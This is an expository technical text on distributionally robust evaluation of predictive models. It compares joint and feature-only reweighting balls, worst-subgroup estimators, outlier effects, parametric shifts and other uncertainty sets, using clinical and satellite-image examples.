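Suppose a classifier has a 10% chance of being wrong about each person. At ρ = 0.25, the zero-one formula gives a worst-case error rate of 25%. No change in the mix of people could produce that rate, because everyone has the same risk. The ball reaches 25% by giving more weight to the people the classifier happened to get wrong. If the ball allows reweighting only by people's features, the worst-case error rate is 10% at any radius.

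The 25% describes a possible population, one where everyone's chance of error has risen to 25%. A new illness with familiar symptoms might cause this. But an analyst who set the radius from past changes in age and diagnosis wanted to know how much the error could rise if the mix of patients changed, and the 25% doesn't measure that.

The variance of the losses shows how much the two answers can differ. Write μ(x) for the average loss among people with features x. Then

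$$V=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mu(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\ell\mid x)\big].$$

The joint ball, which reweights features and outcomes together, uses all of V in the square-root formula. A ball on features uses only the first term, the part of V that comes from differences in error rate across feature values. If half of the patients have an error rate of 5% and the other half 15%, V is 0.09, but the difference between the two groups accounts for only 0.0025 of it. At ρ = 0.25, the worst-case error rate is 25% with the joint ball and 12.5% with the ball on features.

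In that example, the joint figure is higher than the error rate of either kind of patient, which is a clear sign that the search has given more weight to cases the rule got wrong by chance. Another useful check is to try to predict the weights from the features on held-out cases. If no model can, the heavily weighted people differ from the others only by chance or in something that nobody recorded.

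### Averaging the loss given the features

The remedy is to replace each person's loss with the average loss of people like them. Li and colleagues, in their work on worst-case subpopulations, choose a set of attributes Z and look for the worst subgroup that those attributes can define, provided it makes up at least a share α of the population. Nobody observes the average loss given Z, so they estimate it:

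1. Split the held-out cases into folds and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, train a second model to predict the loss from Z.
3. Predict the losses in the fold set aside, and average the highest share α of the predictions.
4. Add the average gap between actual and predicted losses among the cases in that share.
5. Repeat for every fold and average the results.

The predictions in steps 3 and 4 nearly cancel, leaving the actual average loss in the group that the second model picked as the worst. If the model predicts an average loss of 0.30 for the worst fifth and the actual average in that group is 0.22, the estimate is about 0.22. A poor second model picks the wrong group, so it tends to make the estimate too low. With a chi-squared ball, one can similarly compute the weights from the predicted losses and apply them to the actual losses.

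For a group decision, the analyst can estimate each person's chance of needing treatment, simulate outcomes for the whole group several times, and average the decision loss. The worst-case search then can't pick out the patients whose outcomes happened to contradict their scores.

Li and colleagues prove that their estimate has the usual 1/√n precision as long as the second model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). They also argue that the published proof for a similar estimator, from Subbaswamy and colleagues, is wrong. That estimator estimates the cut-off for the worst group separately, and Li and colleagues argue that errors in the cut-off bias the result. Even if the proof is wrong, the claim of bias looks too strong. The true cut-off minimises the dual formula, so a small error in the cut-off changes the result very little. For example, if average losses are spread evenly between 0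 and 1, the worst fifth starts at 0.8 and has a mean of 0.9. A cut-off of 0.75 gives 0.906 and one of 0.775 gives 0.902, so halving the error in the cut-off cuts the error in the result to a quarter.

Averaging has a more serious drawback than the extra model, because the evaluation can no longer detect changes in outcomes given the features. If a new illness did raise everyone's error rate from 10% to 25%, the worst-case error rate over the ball on features would still be 10%. The choice of Z also matters. In a study of satellite images, Li and colleagues first defined subgroups by information such as location, date and cloud cover. When they added the true type of land use, the worst cases became much worse.

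The same study offers some evidence that the method can predict real failures. It compared four models with accuracies between 59% and 61% on images taken up to 2013. A standard network trained to rely on relationships that hold across regions and years had the lowest average loss. A model based on CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, had the lowest worst-case subgroup loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and the other network 51%. On images from Africa, the CLIP model was 38% accurate and the other network 31%. But this is one comparison of four models, and earlier work had already found CLIP unusually robust.

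In a second study of 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the worst-case check supported the simplest model, linear regression. It predicted doses about as well as three alternatives, including random forests, for every size of subgroup. All four models did badly in small subgroups, where the loss was up to six times the average.

### When the ranking never changes

The joint ball has another weakness when classifiers are judged by error rate. Its worst case never reverses their ranking by ordinary error rate, as the zero-one formula showed. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this for the whole family of divergences that includes chi-squared, in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* The breakdown radius doesn't help either, because at a given tolerance it is the same for all classifiers with the same error rate, whatever kind of people they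 misclassify.

The objection doesn't apply to losses of varying size, such as cross-entropy or squared error. It also fails if everyone in a group must gain or lose weight together. Suppose classifier A has an error rate of 2% for four fifths of patients and 42% for the rest, and classifier B has 12% for everyone. At ρ = 0.25:

| | Ordinary error rate | Worst case, joint ball | Worst case, reweighting the two groups |
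|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Classifier B | 12% | 28% | 12% |

Hu and colleagues recommend reweighting groups in this way. For a separable loss, this uses the two-level set with the individual radius at zero. In their experiments, which used Kullback–Leibler divergence, the order often reversed. On a letter-recognition dataset, the error rate was 14.3% with ordinary training and 19.3% with training against shifts in the mix of classes. When the mix could shift, the worst-case rates were 36.6% with ordinary training and 22.5% with training against shifts. On one of the eight datasets, training against shifts brought no such gain.

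The objection does not always apply to group decisions, even when the loss is always 0 or 1. Suppose two patients, each drawn from the same eight records, arrive for one place, and the loss is 1 if the place goes to the one who would benefit less. Rule A ranks the eight patients correctly except that it swaps four pairs of neighbours. Rule B's only error is to rank one patient three places too high. Rule A is wrong for four pairs and rule B for three, so with equal weights on the records their expected losses are 0.125 and 0.094.

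At ρ = 1, rule A's worst case is only 0.25, because its mistakes involve separate pairs and the weight has to be divided among them. Rule B makes fewer mistakes, but its worst case is at least 0.43 because they all involve the same patient. A weight of 0.36 on that patient, 0.2 on each of the three patients wrongly ranked below them, and 0.01 on each of the others produces this value.

The order stays fixed if each case is a whole recorded day with a loss of 0 or 1 and only the weights of the days change. Reweighting the individuals within a day changes the order.

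### Mislabelled records and outliers

A wrong record often has a very large loss, so the worst-case search gives it extra weight. Suppose 999 patients have losses with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and a typing error gives one more patient a loss of 100. The ordinary average rises from 1 to 1.10, but the worst case at ρ = 0.25 rises from 1.5 to 2.7. The bad record has 16 times the weight it has in the ordinary average and accounts for more than half of the worst-case loss.

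Wrong labels distort error rates in a similar way. If 1% of recorded outcomes are wrong, a perfect classifier appears to have an error rate of 1% and a worst case of 6%. In a group decision, the number of places limits the regret, but one wrong label can still change it a great deal. In the earlier example with patients a, b and c and a single treatment, the worst-case regret at ρ = 0.5 was 0.5. If patient a was wrongly recorded as needing treatment, nobody needed it and the regret is always zero.

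Hu and colleagues warn that training a regression model against such a ball can make it extremely sensitive to outliers. They suspect that outliers also explain why the joint ball did badly in their classification experiments, though they didn't test this.

Correcting only the most heavily weighted records biases the result, because wrong labels that make the rule look better than it is get little weight and go unchecked. Rechecking a random sample as well is safer, ideally with staff who don't know the model's predictions. The analyst can then use the share of wrong labels in that sample, say 1%, to estimate how much of the worst case comes from labeling errors.

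Averaging the loss given the features also helps, because one typing error has little effect among many similar patients, but it won't correct for a clinic that systematically miscodes a whole group.

### Mixtures that no population resembles

The worst-case mixture of records can be unrealistic even when each heavily weighted record is correct. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* gives the example of a model that uses a doctor's order for a laboratory test as a sign of disease. The worst population for this model is one where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

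This doesn't take a very large ball. Suppose doctors test 25% of healthy patients and 75% of sick ones. At ρ = 0.33, the ball includes a population in which doctors test half of each group, so whether a patient is tested is unrelated to whether they are sick. At any larger radius, it includes populations where healthy patients are more likely than sick ones to be tested.

An analyst can detect an unrealistic worst-case mixture by comparing the weighted population with the records, including how pairs of variables relate. A clinician can then judge whether any hospital might have such a population. If past data cover many months or sites, the analyst can also measure how far the weighted mix is from the nearest real one. The clinician could be wrong to doubt a population, because a new testing policy could suddenly change what a test order means. But if the population is impossible, a high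 loss in it is not a reason to reject the model.

Sometimes the mixture is plausible but includes mostly people whose outcomes no model could predict well. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that such differences between patient groups make "worst case" hard to define. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 30% in one group and 5% in another, and the model's rates are 31% and 15%. A search for the highest error rate selects the first group, though no model could do much better there, while a search for the largest gap between the model's rate and the lowest achievable rate selects the second. The error rate is the right measure for deciding whether to use the model, and the gap is more useful for deciding what to improve. In practice, the lowest achievable rate is unknown, so one would compare the model with the best available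 alternative.

### Sets that use more knowledge

An analyst who knows something about the likely shift can rule out many of these populations in advance. Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed, those whose distribution may shift given the fixed ones, and the rest, whose distribution given the other two groups stays the same. They then find the worst share of cases within each level of the fixed variables.

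Suppose half of the patients are young and half are old, and doctors have tested half of each group. The average losses are:

| | Not tested | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Old | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The worst half of all patients is everyone who is old, with a loss of 0.30, so this figure describes an older population. If the age mix has to stay the same, the worst half is everyone who had a test, and their loss of 0.275 describes a change in testing. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same effect with a real diagnostic model. When all the features could shift, the ages in the worst 60% of cases differed substantially from those in the data, but when only test orders could shift, the ages stayed the same.

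Keeping age and disease fixed doesn't prevent the perverse testing policy above. If doctors test 25% of healthy patients and 75% of sick ones, the worst fifth of each group can still be all tested patients among the healthy and all untested patients among the sick. *Parametric Robustness Sets* therefore restricts the form of the change. Here, it adds δ to the log-odds that a doctor orders the test, and limits the size of δ. If δ is the same for everyone, then for any value of δ, sick patients remain more likely than healthy ones to get the test. For example, δ = 1 raises the testing rate from 25% to 48% among healthy patients and from 75% to 89% among sick ones.

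The method approximates the loss by a quadratic function of δ, which makes the search fast and avoids the extreme weights that direct reweighting can require. The approximation suits small shifts. The analyst must also choose the right form for the shift, since a single δ would miss a policy that cut testing only among the sick.

Some methods instead treat shifts in features and shifts in outcomes separately. In *Factored DRO*, Mu, Chandak and colleagues choose which message to send people to encourage them to vote. They set one radius for changes in the population and another for changes in how people respond. They find the worst average response for each kind of person, then the worst mix of people, which is the same order of calculation as in the two-level set.

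The two kinds of patient have error rates of 5% and 15%. With a chi-squared radius of 0.04 for outcomes, these rates can rise to 9.4% and 22.1%. A radius of 0.25 for features then gives a worst-case overall error rate of 18.9%. A single ball large enough to contain all these shifts would have a radius of 0.30 and give 26.4%, because all of that radius could go to shifts in outcomes.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, allow only the distribution of outcomes given the features to change. They argue that a new site's features are often available before its outcomes, so an analyst can correct for a change in features directly and use the worst case only for the change that can't yet be measured. This is a good argument if the new site has shared its records, but it doesn't help with next winter's patients, whose features nobody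 knows yet.

All these sets reweight recorded values in some way, so they can't represent a new thermometer that reads half a degree too high. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let each record change its features as well as its weight. In the chi-squared version, moving a record a distance d and changing its relative weight from 1 to w costs

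$$\theta_1\,w\,d^2+\theta_2\,(w-1)^2 .$$

One alternative is to find the smallest average penalty for changing the data enough to raise the loss to a chosen level, which is similar to a breakdown radius. θ₁ scales the penalty for moving data points and θ₂ scales the penalty for reweighting them, so an infinite θ₁ allows only reweighting and an infinite θ₂ allows only movement. Suppose a model is wrong about one patient in ten, and θ₁ and θ₂ both equal θ. Doubling the error rate by reweighting has a penalty of 0.11θ. Doubling it by moving another tenth of the patients, each by the distance d needed to cause an error, has a penalty of 0.1d²θ, which is smaller if d is below about 1.05. The answer therefore depends on θ₁, θ₂ and the units of distance, and none of these is obvious. For example, it is unclear how far apart to place a 40-year-old with asthma and a 60-year-old without it.

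Letting each record move in whatever direction does the most harm can also produce implausible populations. Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, study inputs that form a table, such as electricity demand by region and hour. They require every record to move along a few shared patterns, for example a rise in evening demand across neighbouring regions.

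This restriction can only lower the worst case, and they derive bounds on how much. Suppose the loss is linear in demand, rising by 3 for each unit in one region and by 4 for each unit in another. Unrestricted changes of average size 1 can add 5 to the loss, while changes of the same size that affect both regions equally can add 4.95. If the loss instead falls by 4 for each unit of demand in the second region, unrestricted changes can still add 5, but equal changes can add only 0.71. The patterns that matter most for the loss may therefore differ from those that explain most of the ordinary variation in demand.

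### Which kind of shift to expect

The choice between these sets depends heavily on whether the distribution of features will change or the distribution of outcomes given features. Wang and colleagues give examples of both, but these can't establish which is more common. The fall in accuracy on the satellite images can't establish this either, because the places photographed and the appearance of each type of land use could both have changed.

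A department with outcomes from two periods can measure how much of a rise in error comes from each kind of shift. Suppose a model's error rate rose from 10% to 16%. Last year, half of the patients were in a group, defined by their features, with a 5% error rate, and half were in a group with a 15% error rate. This year, the shares are 30% and 70%. With last year's error rates, the new mix would give 12%, so two points of the increase come from the change in the mix of features and four from a change in outcomes given the features.

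Whether a change counts as a shift in features or in outcomes depends on what the hospital records. If patients arrive sicker but nobody records severity, the change looks like a shift in outcomes. If the hospital recorded a severity score, part of the change would show up as a shift in features instead. A ball on features is therefore safer when the features include most of what affects the outcome.

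### Matching the set to the shift

| What is known about the likely shift | Suitable set | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The new site's features are known, and outcomes should depend on them as before | None: reweight the records to the new mix | The new site's features |
| The mix of people may change in an unknown way, but outcomes given features should not | Worst subgroup, or a ball on features | The relevant features and a model of the loss |
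| One practice may change while the population stays the same | Shifts in chosen variables, with others fixed | Which variables can shift, and models of the loss and the cut-off |
| The form of the change is also known | Parametric shifts | The form and a limit on its size |
| Features are stable or already corrected for, but outcomes may change | A ball on outcomes given features | A radius for outcomes |
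| Features and outcomes may change by different amounts | Separate radii | Two radii and enough data on each kind of person |
| Measurements or recording may change | Movement of records as well as reweighting | A distance between records and two prices |
| Inputs will move along known patterns | Low-rank movement | The patterns and a limit on the size of the movement |
| Almost nothing is known | Joint ball | One radius |

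If a decision concerns a whole group, these choices apply to the individuals within each instance, and a separate radius can still cover changes between instances. Most of the published methods in the table assume separable losses, so using them with a decision loss requires a new search for the worst case. The simplest change is to keep the two-level set and average each group's loss over simulated outcomes.

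When it isn't clear whether the relation between features and outcomes will change, it helps to compute the worst case over both the joint ball and the ball on features. In the example at the start, these were 25% and 10%. A hospital can plan for 10% if it trusts that relation to hold, but it can't rule out 25% if it expects a new illness or treatment.
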